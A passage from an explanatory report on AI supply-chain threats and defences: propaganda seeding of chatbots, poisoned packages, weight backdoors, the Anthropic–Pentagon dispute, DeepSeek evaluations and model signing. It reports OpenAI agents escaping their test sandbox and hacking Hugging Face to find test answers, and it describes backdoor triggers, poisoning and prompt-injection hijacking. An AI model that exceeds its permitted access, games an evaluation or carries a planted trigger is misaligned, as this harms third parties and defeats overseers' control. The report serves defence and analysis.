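Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could get false text into training data, and the Pravda network seems to be trying something similar on a large scale. Its sites, about 150 in all, republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites have few human readers and are awkward to use, the project suggested in February 2025 that they might be intended for the software that collects text for AI models, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

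NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested the idea a month later. It chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and asked ten leading chatbots about each in three ways, collecting 450 answers. About 33% repeated the false claim, 48% rejected it and 18% gave no useful answer. Fifty-six answers, or about one in eight, linked to articles from the network. In October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group in London, found Russian state-attributed sources in 18% of the answers that four chatbots gave to questions about the war in Ukraine. That figure includes well-known outlets as well as the Pravda sites, and an answer can cite a source without endorsing it.

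*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) disputed NewsGuard's interpretation. The researchers tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, while 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning about them. Most of these references appeared in answers about obscure claims that few reliable outlets had covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots cited the network mainly because their searches found little else, and saw little evidence that anyone had successfully manipulated the chatbots.

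Much of the disagreement comes from how the questions were worded. Of NewsGuard's three versions, only one was neutral; another assumed the claim was true, and the third asked for text that would spread it. This is a reasonable way to test whether a chatbot can be made to repeat propaganda, but it will give a higher rate than ordinary users would see. The lower figure is a better guide to everyday use, though it covers few topics and would presumably be higher for people who already believe the claims.

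Neither audit shows that the network changed any model's weights. These chatbots can search the web while they answer, and the links suggest that they often found the articles that way. The operator can fix that by blocking the sites, but if the false claims were in the weights, the developer would have to retrain the model. An auditor could distinguish the two cases by turning off web search and comparing models trained before and after the articles appeared.

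The laboratory results don't settle the question either. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to teach a model to respond to a rare trigger that no other text mentioned. The Pravda network, by contrast, aims to change a model's ordinary answers about subjects already covered by thousands of accurate articles in its training data. Many of the network's articles are copies or translations of one another, and deduplication will remove some of them, so the number published is poor evidence of how much of its text ended up in training data.

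### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, intruders gained access to parts of Hugging Face itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an AI agent system that had reached internal datasets and stolen credentials, but did not identify who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had turned off some of its models' safeguards to test how well they could hack, and the models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's later technical report attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol also involved.

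The agents escaped their test environment through an unknown flaw in a software proxy and entered Hugging Face using a dataset that made the company's servers run the agents' code. They reached its production systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut them off on Monday. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which summarises the reports published over the following weeks, says they accessed an internal database, several groups of production servers and a small number of source-code repositories. They also gained permission to make changes. Security controls blocked 84 attempts to reach stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still obtained one record containing 136 keys.

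Hugging Face discovered the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort through security alerts. The company then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. OpenAI's security team had separately noticed the unusual activity on its own side.

How confident we can be that nobody altered a model depends on how thoroughly someone checked. Hugging Face said that its published software packages and container images (ready-made bundles of software) had been "verified clean". It made a weaker statement about public models, datasets and hosted apps, saying only that it had found no evidence of tampering, and it didn't explain in its disclosure what it had looked at. A strong check would compare the current hash of every public model with a record made before 11 July and kept where the agents couldn't change it. Anyone who recorded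 the hash of a downloaded model before that date could do the same for that model.

The company later found no unauthorised change that had shipped in its software, and no changes to the database from the machines it examined. Tampering is also unlikely because the agents were looking for test answers, and altering a stranger's model wouldn't have helped them. But someone with the same access who wanted to replace a popular model would have had about two and a half days inside, over a weekend, with permission to write to some systems. It isn't publicly clear whether that permission extended to the stored models.

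The agents also attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure. In its July announcement, OpenAI didn't mention checking its stored models or training data. An intruder could do the most harm in a developer's research systems, because an altered checkpoint there could become the official release.

### Poisoned packages for building AI systems

Attackers can also reach models through the software that developers install. On 17 November 2026, an unknown attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's free package for building AI agents. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis by the security company Wiz, found that they contained a credential-stealing program. The program ran whenever someone started Python, the programming language the package is written in, even if they never used the package.

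The program looked mainly for credentials to Microsoft's cloud and to the automated systems that companies use to build software. It also collected Hugging Face tokens, which let a program log in to an account there. If a stolen token had write permission, the attacker could replace the account's models with altered copies. These copies would appear under the real owner's name, so a downloader who trusted the account would have no reason to suspect them.

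Security researchers were examining the first malicious version within about half an hour. It was detected in part because it had no counterpart in Microsoft's public source code. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) points out that the attacker could still upload the second version after the first was gone. Both were gone within an hour of the initial upload.

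The damage was probably limited. People download the package about 41,000 times a week, or roughly 240 times an hour, so there would have been around 200 downloads during the attack if they were evenly spread. Some of those would have been of an older, safe version. The attacker also sent the stolen data to a free web service that limits how many messages it records, and Wiz confirmed that the service had captured at most 50. Even one of those messages could contain the keys to a company's entire cloud account.

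By 22 November, Microsoft hadn't explained how the attacker published under its name. The only public comment KBY Technologies could find was that Microsoft had made some repositories private while it investigated. It is therefore unknown whether any of the affected organisations checked their models. The usual response to stolen credentials is to replace them, which keeps the thief out but doesn't undo changes already made.

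A similar attack in March 2026 hit LiteLLM, a package that lets a program use many companies' models through a single interface. A criminal group known as TeamPCP published two malicious versions after stealing the project's publishing credentials through a compromised security scanner. These versions also collected passwords and keys. A developer discovered the attack within hours, largely by luck, because a mistake in the malicious code made the developer's computer run out of memory. The developer investigated and warned others.

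LiteLLM only passes requests to models, so it had no weights to check. The attack affected companies that had installed it, including Mercor, which hires experts to write and grade training data for large AI developers. Public reports describe stolen data, and there is no public evidence that anyone altered what Mercor delivered. But an intruder who could edit those files could have poisoned post-training examples, which outsiders otherwise find hard to reach. The developers who bought the data could check for this only if they had copies from before the attack or could recognise a bad example.

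### Whether anyone has confirmed a planted backdoor

As of early December 2026, no publicly confirmed case exists of an outsider planting a backdoor in the weights of a deployed model. The closest public example is a 2023 demonstration by the French company Mithril Security. The company edited the weights of an open model so that it named the wrong man as the first on the Moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name that resembled the original developer's. Mithril announced what it had done, and the false answer didn't depend on a hidden trigger.

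To confirm tampering, an investigator would have to find the trigger, show that it reliably produces the payload, rule out an accident such as the false shortcuts that caused errors in the TrojAI detectors, and trace the behaviour to someone outside the developer. The DeepSeek result meets only some of these requirements, because nobody outside the company can determine what caused it. A backdoor from poisoned web pages would be harder still to trace, since the developer would need to have kept the training data and be willing to search it.

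Microsoft says it hasn't seen anyone use Lazarus, the method of planting a backdoor in a few idle neurons (Kobie, *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, November 2026). The company is well placed to notice such tampering, but its statement covers only this method, and the detector for it is new and misses some edited models.

How much the lack of cases shows depends on how likely it is that someone would have discovered one. Suppose each backdoored model in use has a 1% chance of being found and publicly reported, independently of the others. The table gives the probability of hearing nothing at all, and compares it with a world in which the chance is 10%:

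| Backdoored models in use | Probability of no report, if each has a 1% chance of discovery | Probability of no report, if each has a 10% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% |
| 500 | 0.7% | Practically zero |

Nobody knows how likely a backdoor is to be discovered and publicly reported, but the chance is probably low. Few organisations scan weights, the scanners work only on certain kinds of backdoor, and a company that found one in its own product might prefer not to announce it. If the chance is near 1%, the absence of reports is decent evidence against there being many hundreds of backdoored models, but almost no evidence against there being ten. One backdoor in a military system or a popular coding agent could matter more than hundreds in models that nobody uses.

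The lack of reports is stronger evidence about backdoors that attackers have already used. A payload that downloads a program or sends out a customer's data leaves traces on ordinary computers and networks, where security teams look, so they could find the damage first and trace it back to the model. A backdoor still waiting for its trigger leaves no such traces, and neither does one whose payload looks like a common mistake, such as a wrong answer or a flaw in a program.

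Attackers may also have had little reason to put backdoors in model weights. The people behind the Malspark models wanted passwords and cryptocurrency, and they could try to steal both by adding text to a template and a program to a file. Stolen credentials bring in money within hours, whereas a backdoor in the weights takes more skill and may never activate. This suggests that ordinary criminals will be slow to adopt such backdoors as long as the simpler methods work. It applies much less to a government that wants a rival's system to fail at a particular moment, since it can wait and has strong reason to keep the backdoor secret.

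## Government and military records: who is trusted to supply AI

A government that might sabotage a rival's AI also has to buy AI for its own forces, usually from companies whose models it can't interpret any better than other customers can. Laws, court filings and published tests show what officials say they fear, what duties they place on suppliers and which companies they exclude, but not whether the systems in use have been tampered with. In the lawsuit described below, for instance, a Pentagon official mentioned an audit of a supplier's technology for malicious or accidental intrusions. The government never claimed in court that the audit had found wrongdoing, but the public doesn't know what the auditors examined or whether they could have found a hidden trigger.

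### A supplier the Pentagon stopped trusting

In March 2026, the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic was the first American company the department had given this designation, according to *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Mayer Brown.

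Both sides accept most of the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), one of two major rulings on the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and later an agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025, it asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the designation.

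A four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated three days later, made the technical case for it. Michael wrote that AI models are acutely vulnerable to manipulation and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if it felt someone had crossed its red lines. He said the department would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. Press reports in the court record linked this complaint to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, and Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

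A model's developer has all the access that outside attackers struggle to get, because it chooses the training data, sets the weights and packages each release. An army that uses the model therefore has to trust the developer not to tamper with it.

Anthropic replied that it loses this access once it delivers a model. It told the court that it had no "kill switch", as Miller and Swift (2026), in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*, reported. Two of its executives gave a fuller account in sworn declarations, which the government did not rebut:

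- Anthropic supplies the model to the department or a main contractor, and after that it can't access, alter or shut down the model.
- A deployed model is static, so it doesn't change or degrade by itself.
- Anthropic can't update Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which replaces the old one only after the department has tested and approved it.
- Anthropic can't see what the department's users type. Claude Gov has a monitor that records risk scores, but the company can't read them and the monitor can't intervene.

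So the two restrictions that caused the dispute existed only on paper. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the department's systems.

The government then changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he left this out and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were telling the court that the department's true concern was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a later model before delivering it, rather than real-time access. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

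### What an inspection could settle

The government stopped arguing over whether Anthropic can access a running model. This is a question of ordinary computer security. Without understanding the model's weights, engineers can check which network connections exist and who has permission to change the files.

Refusals that a developer openly trains into a model are also easy to measure. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency could see the refusals, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The department could give a new model thousands of the tasks it expects to need done and count the refusals.

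Ruling out a hidden backdoor in a later version is much harder. The California court relied on the department's existing tests, in which the department and cloud companies give each new model prompts that imitate real uses and compare its behaviour with baselines and human answers. The government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a planted vulnerability, so the court sided with Anthropic on this point.

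Technically, the point is weaker than the ruling makes it seem. A backdoored model could pass these tests because realistic prompts are unlikely to include the one place name or date that a saboteur chose as a trigger. The poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained also passed their tests. Comparing hashes doesn't help, because a new version is supposed to differ from the old one, and there is no trusted original when the developer is the suspect.

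Even a fairly good detector might not end the argument. The formula that Zeng and colleagues devised caught 91.4% of edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7% of unedited ones. Suppose, generously, that it worked equally well on anything a dishonest developer might do, and that two buyers use it:

| The buyer's initial estimate that the developer tampered | After the detector flags the model | After the detector passes it |
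|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 90% | 9% |

A buyer who distrusts the supplier is as worried after a model passes the test as a trusting buyer is after a model fails it. The test result changes how worried each buyer is, but their opinion of the supplier matters just as much.

Opacity also gives the department no reason to prefer one supplier to another, since it can't rule out a backdoor in Claude or in whatever replaces Claude. The California court found that the only factor specific to Anthropic was "trust", and that the government's main reason for distrust was the company's public criticism.

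The government's own conduct made it harder to believe that it really feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency began deploying Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever its contract said. If so, accepting the department's terms would not have made Anthropic a safer supplier.

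The designation also left open an obvious route for tampering. The Justice Department told the California court that it would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system, as the law firm Wiley reports in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A poisoned coding model could put flaws into that software, so someone mainly worried about poisoning would probably have restricted this use first.

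### Two laws and two rulings

The department had used two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
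| Which court decided | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In California, the judge read section 3252 as a law against covert acts such as hacking and hidden malicious code. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, so the law didn't cover them. The judge also found that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a hearing beforehand and failed to consider milder measures. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

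The D.C. Circuit's majority reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) without finding that Anthropic had hidden anything. It relied on restrictions that Anthropic admits training into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. In the majority's view, the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work that the department considered authorised and necessary, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The judges held that good intentions made no difference under section 4713. They answered the point about the missing kill switch by noting that the department can't keep using the same version for ever and that Anthropic trains every new one.

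The majority's last argument is its best. Models improve so quickly that an army with a frozen copy would soon be using an outdated one, so a promise about access after delivery covers only the current version. But the argument applies to every developer that keeps training new models, and under it an openly announced design choice counts as manipulation. Judge Henderson, who dissented, would have limited that term to intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the department's demands and being called a national security threat.

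Commentators have divided in much the same way as the courts. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the D.C. Circuit had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words indicated a different kind of threat.

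On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that it would probably take the case. At the start of December 2026, the section 4713 exclusion was still in force and the department could keep removing Claude from its systems. The section 3252 designation was void, though Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected the government to appeal.

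Neither ruling is evidence that anyone tampered with Claude. The government told the California court about a risk but never claimed to have found a backdoor. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion because of restrictions everybody knew about.

### Tests of Chinese models

American officials distrust Chinese models by default, but they can download the weights and test them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, does this testing. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 tasked it with assessing adversaries' AI systems, including for possible backdoors.

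CAISI published its evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that September. It measured the models' capability, their cost, and how easily outsiders could misuse or mislead them. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they were reading. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, the same model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

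These tests measured security and bias, and none of them looked for a backdoor. Prompt injection works even on a model that nobody has tampered with, so a high hijacking rate suggests weak defences but does not show that anyone planted a weakness. Weak defences may well be the more pressing problem for a company choosing a model, since anyone who can get the agent to read their text can exploit them. A model could also do well on all of these tests and still contain a trigger. CrowdStrike's test with political words came closer to looking for one, but it could not establish whether the extra flaws were deliberate.

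In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress told the Defense Department to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems and remove any already there, with exceptions for purposes such as research. Excluding a supplier by origin makes some sense when no test can show that its models haven't been tampered with. But because the ban is based on origin, it isn't evidence about what the models contain, and it doesn't cover a backdoor in an American model or in an American company's training data.

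### Duties on suppliers and tests for the battlefield

The same act deals with tampering more directly. Congress ordered the department to adopt a security policy for all its AI, covering threats such as altered models, malicious code in model files, prompt injection and supply chain attacks. It also ordered a framework of security requirements for companies that supply AI to the department. The framework must address risks including data poisoning, tampering and insider threats.

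This gives the department a reason to ask suppliers about checkpoints and training data, which buyers often neglect. How much it achieves depends on what officials accept as proof. A supplier can use its records to show who had permission to overwrite a checkpoint, but nobody knows how to show that a model has no trigger. A contract that demanded such proof would only lead suppliers to make confident claims they couldn't support.

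In 2025 DARPA, the department's research agency, launched a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to build a red team that tests how well military AI withstands attack. Its targets are autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military expects to field within one to three years. According to DARPA, researchers had shown in laboratories that poisoned data and deceptive patches could defeat AI, but the military had no established way to test this under operational conditions. The team is therefore meant to combine attacks on the AI with cyberattacks, electronic warfare and physical deception.

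Experiments that digitally insert patches into military imagery leave this gap. DARPA's public description of SABER gives aims and methods but no success rates. A red team, like any tester, can also miss a backdoor if nobody tries its trigger.

### Sabotage between states

States have sabotaged one another through software before. The best-documented case is Stuxnet, a program built to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium. Researchers discovered it in 2010, after it had infected computers far beyond its target. It did harm only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial controllers. There, for short periods, it sped the centrifuges up well above normal and then slowed them almost to a stop. One version also replayed readings recorded during normal operation, so the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around that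 time, and outside analysts think Stuxnet had broken many of them. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially admitted it.

Stuxnet worked much like an AI backdoor, although it involved no AI. It activated under a condition that occurred almost only at its target, its effects looked like mechanical trouble, and it hid them from ordinary monitoring. Parts of it carried valid digital signatures made with keys stolen from two hardware companies.

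Fast16, malware that the security company SentinelOne described in 2026, is a closer match than Stuxnet for a model that gives wrong answers. Some of its components date from about 2005, several years before anyone found Stuxnet. It changed engineering and scientific programs while they were running, so that their calculations came out slightly wrong. It could also spread to other computers at the same site, so an engineer who repeated the calculation on a colleague's machine might get the same wrong result. Fast16's target and effects are less well documented than Stuxnet's, but it shows that two decades ago somebody thought it was worth building sophisticated malware to cause small errors in a rival's calculations.

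*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will treat advanced AI projects in the same way. A country far ahead in AI might be able to dominate the others, so its rivals would have strong reason to stop it before it succeeded. They could begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as an insider tampering with weights or training data, and go on to open cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. The paper argues that no power can safely bid for dominance, because every power can threaten such sabotage or attacks. It calls the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that this already describes the leading powers' situation.

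It is plausible that states will try to tamper with one another's AI, but less convincing that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. Sabotage deters only if it would reliably stop the project, and a developer that discovers a corrupted training run can return to an earlier checkpoint, so the attacker may gain only a few weeks. Gaining access is perhaps the smaller obstacle, since OpenAI's own agents managed to attack its research infrastructure in July. But a backdoor planted in a rival's system would have to survive further training and remain hidden in models that the rival tests far more thoroughly than someone who downloads a model would.

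A backdoor is also hard to use as a deterrent, because rivals have to know about a deterrent and a backdoor works only while it stays secret. A government could announce in general terms that it can sabotage its rivals, but it couldn't prove this without revealing the method, so the rivals might not believe it.

It can be hard to tell whether an AI system was sabotaged, and by whom, because training runs also fail for ordinary reasons and models learn false shortcuts that look like planted triggers. A state might blame a rival for its own engineers' error, or mistake real sabotage for an accident. Investigators could analyse Stuxnet's code to learn what its makers intended, but when a model's weights have been altered, they may have only its strange behaviour as evidence.

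Mistakes of this kind are most dangerous when the system is military. A government that finds a backdoor in its targeting software will probably wonder what else the attacker has prepared, and whether an attack is coming. It may act before its other systems fail. To limit the danger of escalation, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that the powers make clear in advance which projects would provoke sabotage, keep large data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them to avoid panic. Such openness might show how many chips a country is running, but even an inspector inside the building could not tell from the weights what the system will do.

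## Signing, provenance records and other defences

Nobody can yet show from a model's weights alone that it has no backdoor, so most practical defences concern the people and computers that handle the model. Some make it harder to change a model secretly, while others limit the harm a tampered model can do.

### Signing a model

A developer who publishes an open-weight model can give downloaders a reliable way to check their copies. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a shared format for this. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and others developed it through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The process has five steps:

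1. The developer's software computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights and the settings.
2. It puts the hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. The developer signs the manifest with a private key.
4. The developer publishes the signed manifest as a separate file next to the model.
5. Before loading the model, the downloader's software checks that the signature belongs to the expected developer, hashes its own copy of each file, and compares the results with the manifest.

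If anyone has altered a file since the signing, the check will fail. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition, recommends signing a single list of the files' hashes, because separate signatures would be harder to check and could let the files become inconsistent with one another. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes, so hashing it at one gigabyte a second takes less than two and a half minutes.

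The developer also has to protect the private key. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's model library, that avoids long-lived keys. When someone uploads a model, the library confirms their identity through their account, obtains a short-lived certificate, signs the model and records the signing in a public log. A developer who watches the log could notice if someone else signed a model in their name.

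Suppose the truck company from the first section downloads a signed model whose training data included 250 poisoned documents that the developer never noticed. The finished weights already contained the backdoor when the developer's software hashed them and the developer signed the list of hashes. When the company hashes its copy, every hash matches, because the company has exactly the model that the developer signed. The check would have failed if someone at the library had rewritten seven neurons after the signing.

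The outcome therefore depends on when the tampering happened and whose signature the company expects:

| What happened | What the check reports |
|---|---|
| Poisoned web pages got into the training data | Success |
| An insider replaced the checkpoint after training but before signing | Success |
| Someone altered the library's copy after signing | Failure |
| An attacker signed an altered copy with their own key | Failure, if the company asked for the real developer's signature |
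| An attacker stole the developer's key and signed an altered copy | Success |
| Another program flipped bits in memory after loading | Success, because the check was already over |

CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, to narrow the insider's opportunity to tamper with it. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes signing just before publication, but that signature can't reveal whether someone replaced a checkpoint the day before. *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025) recalls that backdoored software in the SolarWinds attack went unnoticed for months partly because it had a valid signature. Pearcy was writing for HiddenLayer, which sells a model scanner, but Stuxnet's stolen signing keys also support the warning that malicious software can carry a valid signature.

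A signature is also little help to people who choose an unknown publisher. The accounts behind the malicious models in the Malspark scan could have signed their own files. Similarly, a compressed copy doesn't match the original manifest, and a signature from the volunteer who made it identifies the volunteer but doesn't show that the conversion was honest. If the volunteer also published the exact software and settings, someone else could often repeat the conversion and compare hashes.

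NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Elsewhere, adoption seems to depend on what libraries require. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which covered Hugging Face and three registries for other software, found that mandates increased the number of signatures and that dedicated tools improved their quality. The main difficulty was getting maintainers to start signing, as those who did usually continued. This supports having libraries sign models automatically, as in the Kaggle prototype. But a signature protects only users who check it, and many may not. In the old Caffe Model Zoo, for example, no commenter mentioned the mismatched hash.

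### File formats that hold only data

Many developers save models with pickle, Python's standard format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model, and an attacker can add instructions that run other programs. Hugging Face released an alternative, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file holds the weights and a description of how to arrange them, so loading it doesn't run any code from the file.

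*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained a pickle file, and 21%, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded, offered the model only as pickle. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The studies used different methods, and the second covered only new repositories, so the figures don't show how fast pickle use is falling overall. But they suggest that developers now choose pickle much less often for new models, while many older pickle models remain in use.

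Hugging Face has a tool that makes it easy to convert old pickle models to safetensors, and it proposes the new file to the model's owner. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that owners had not accepted 83.5% of these proposals. Owners who do convert a model often keep the pickle file next to the new one for older software.

A user who needs a pickle file can open it with a restricted loader, which allows only a short list of approved operations. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, made its restricted loader the default in late 2024. When Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, 15.4% had at least one model that this loader would reject. Some software packages turn the protection off so that their models will load. The researchers built a loader that works out which operations a given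 package needs. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and opened 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones, taking about 2.6% longer to load them.

Scanners for pickle files avoid the compatibility problem but raise false alarms. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. They also found a way to hide a dangerous operation behind a number that the loader looks up only when it opens the file. Their own scanner caught all 92 malicious models in their collection and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, though they chose the collection themselves.

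A safe format protects the computer that loads the model. It does not remove a backdoor in the weights, because the conversion copies every weight, including any that an attacker has changed. It also does not make the rest of the file safe. Security researchers class GGUF with safetensors because it too stores data instead of loading instructions, but the five models in the Malspark scan were GGUF files with malicious chat templates.

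### Records of data and components

A signed list of finished files is not enough to show where a model came from. On GitHub, the developer ralphbean distinguishes a model's signature from a record of how someone built it and from a bill of materials, which lists the datasets, base models and software that went into it. The model's developer can sign all of these so that nobody can edit them later without being detected.

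*AI Integrity* recommends that developers record the web address and date of each training document, every filter they applied and, for text written by a model, which model wrote it. In *Why securing AI model weights isn't enough*, Banerjee, a co-author of *AI Integrity*, uses an experiment to show why it matters which model wrote the text. Researchers told a model to prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists mentioned no animals. This works only if both models derive from the same base model. A reviewer reading the lists would find nothing wrong, but a record of their source would show that a suspect model had written them.

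Even a complete record may not show what a model will learn from the data. Banerjee describes another experiment in which researchers trained a model to act like the good Terminator from the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, it adopted the aims of the evil one from the first. No training example paired the year with the bad behaviour, so a filter searching for such pairs would have found none.

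Provenance records are most useful after something has gone wrong. If a data supplier reports that an intruder had access to its files in March, a developer with good records can identify which models trained on those files. Banerjee also suggests that, if nobody could have altered the stored training data, the developer could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which might expose both a backdoor and its trigger. This would require at least a third as much computing as pretraining, because training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token and running the finished model takes about two. The developer might also need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

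Few published models have even basic records. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the descriptions of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face. Only 7.1% named a training dataset, so anyone relying on the descriptions could rarely trace a model back to its data. Only 29.6% named a base model, though some of the rest have none because their developers trained them from scratch. Publishers also write these descriptions themselves, and a signature would prove only who made the claim. CoSAI accepts this limit and leaves each customer to decide whose claims to believe, and to stop believing anyone who makes a false one.

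The records also have to work across companies. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that provenance systems need more coordination between institutions than exists yet. Sharif has proposed a format for signed records covering data collection through to the delivery of results, but only as an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless someone renews it.

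### Checking how a model was trained

A developer could sign a false account of a model's training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), proposed ways for someone else to check the account. The developer hands over a transcript with the training data in order, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the next stretch of training, and sees whether the result is close to the following checkpoint.

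The verifier also tests whether each checkpoint fits the data that supposedly came just before it. Models predict text unusually well when they have just trained on it, and this advantage fades. If a developer claims to have used certain documents but used others, the checkpoint may not show the advantage on the claimed documents. Finally, the developer has to commit in advance to a seed, a number from which the software generates all the random choices. A verifier with the seed can regenerate the model's starting weights. This would expose a contractor who used the cosine backdoor described earlier, which depends on tampering with the random numbers.

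These checks caught a wide range of false transcripts in experiments on small language models. They work best against large lies, such as leaving out a whole source of data. If a developer divides training into 1,000 stretches and cheats in five, a verifier who repeats 20 chosen at random has about a 10% chance of repeating at least one of the five. Even if the verifier does repeat one, they could miss a small change, because the same training on different chips gives slightly different weights and the verifier has to tolerate some difference.

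Srivastava, Arora and Boneh addressed this last problem in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). The developer calculates at higher precision than necessary and records how the software rounded borderline numbers, so an auditor with a different kind of chip can reproduce the weights exactly. Any difference is therefore suspicious. The researchers tested the method on an image classifier and a language model with 117 million weights, which is very small by current standards.

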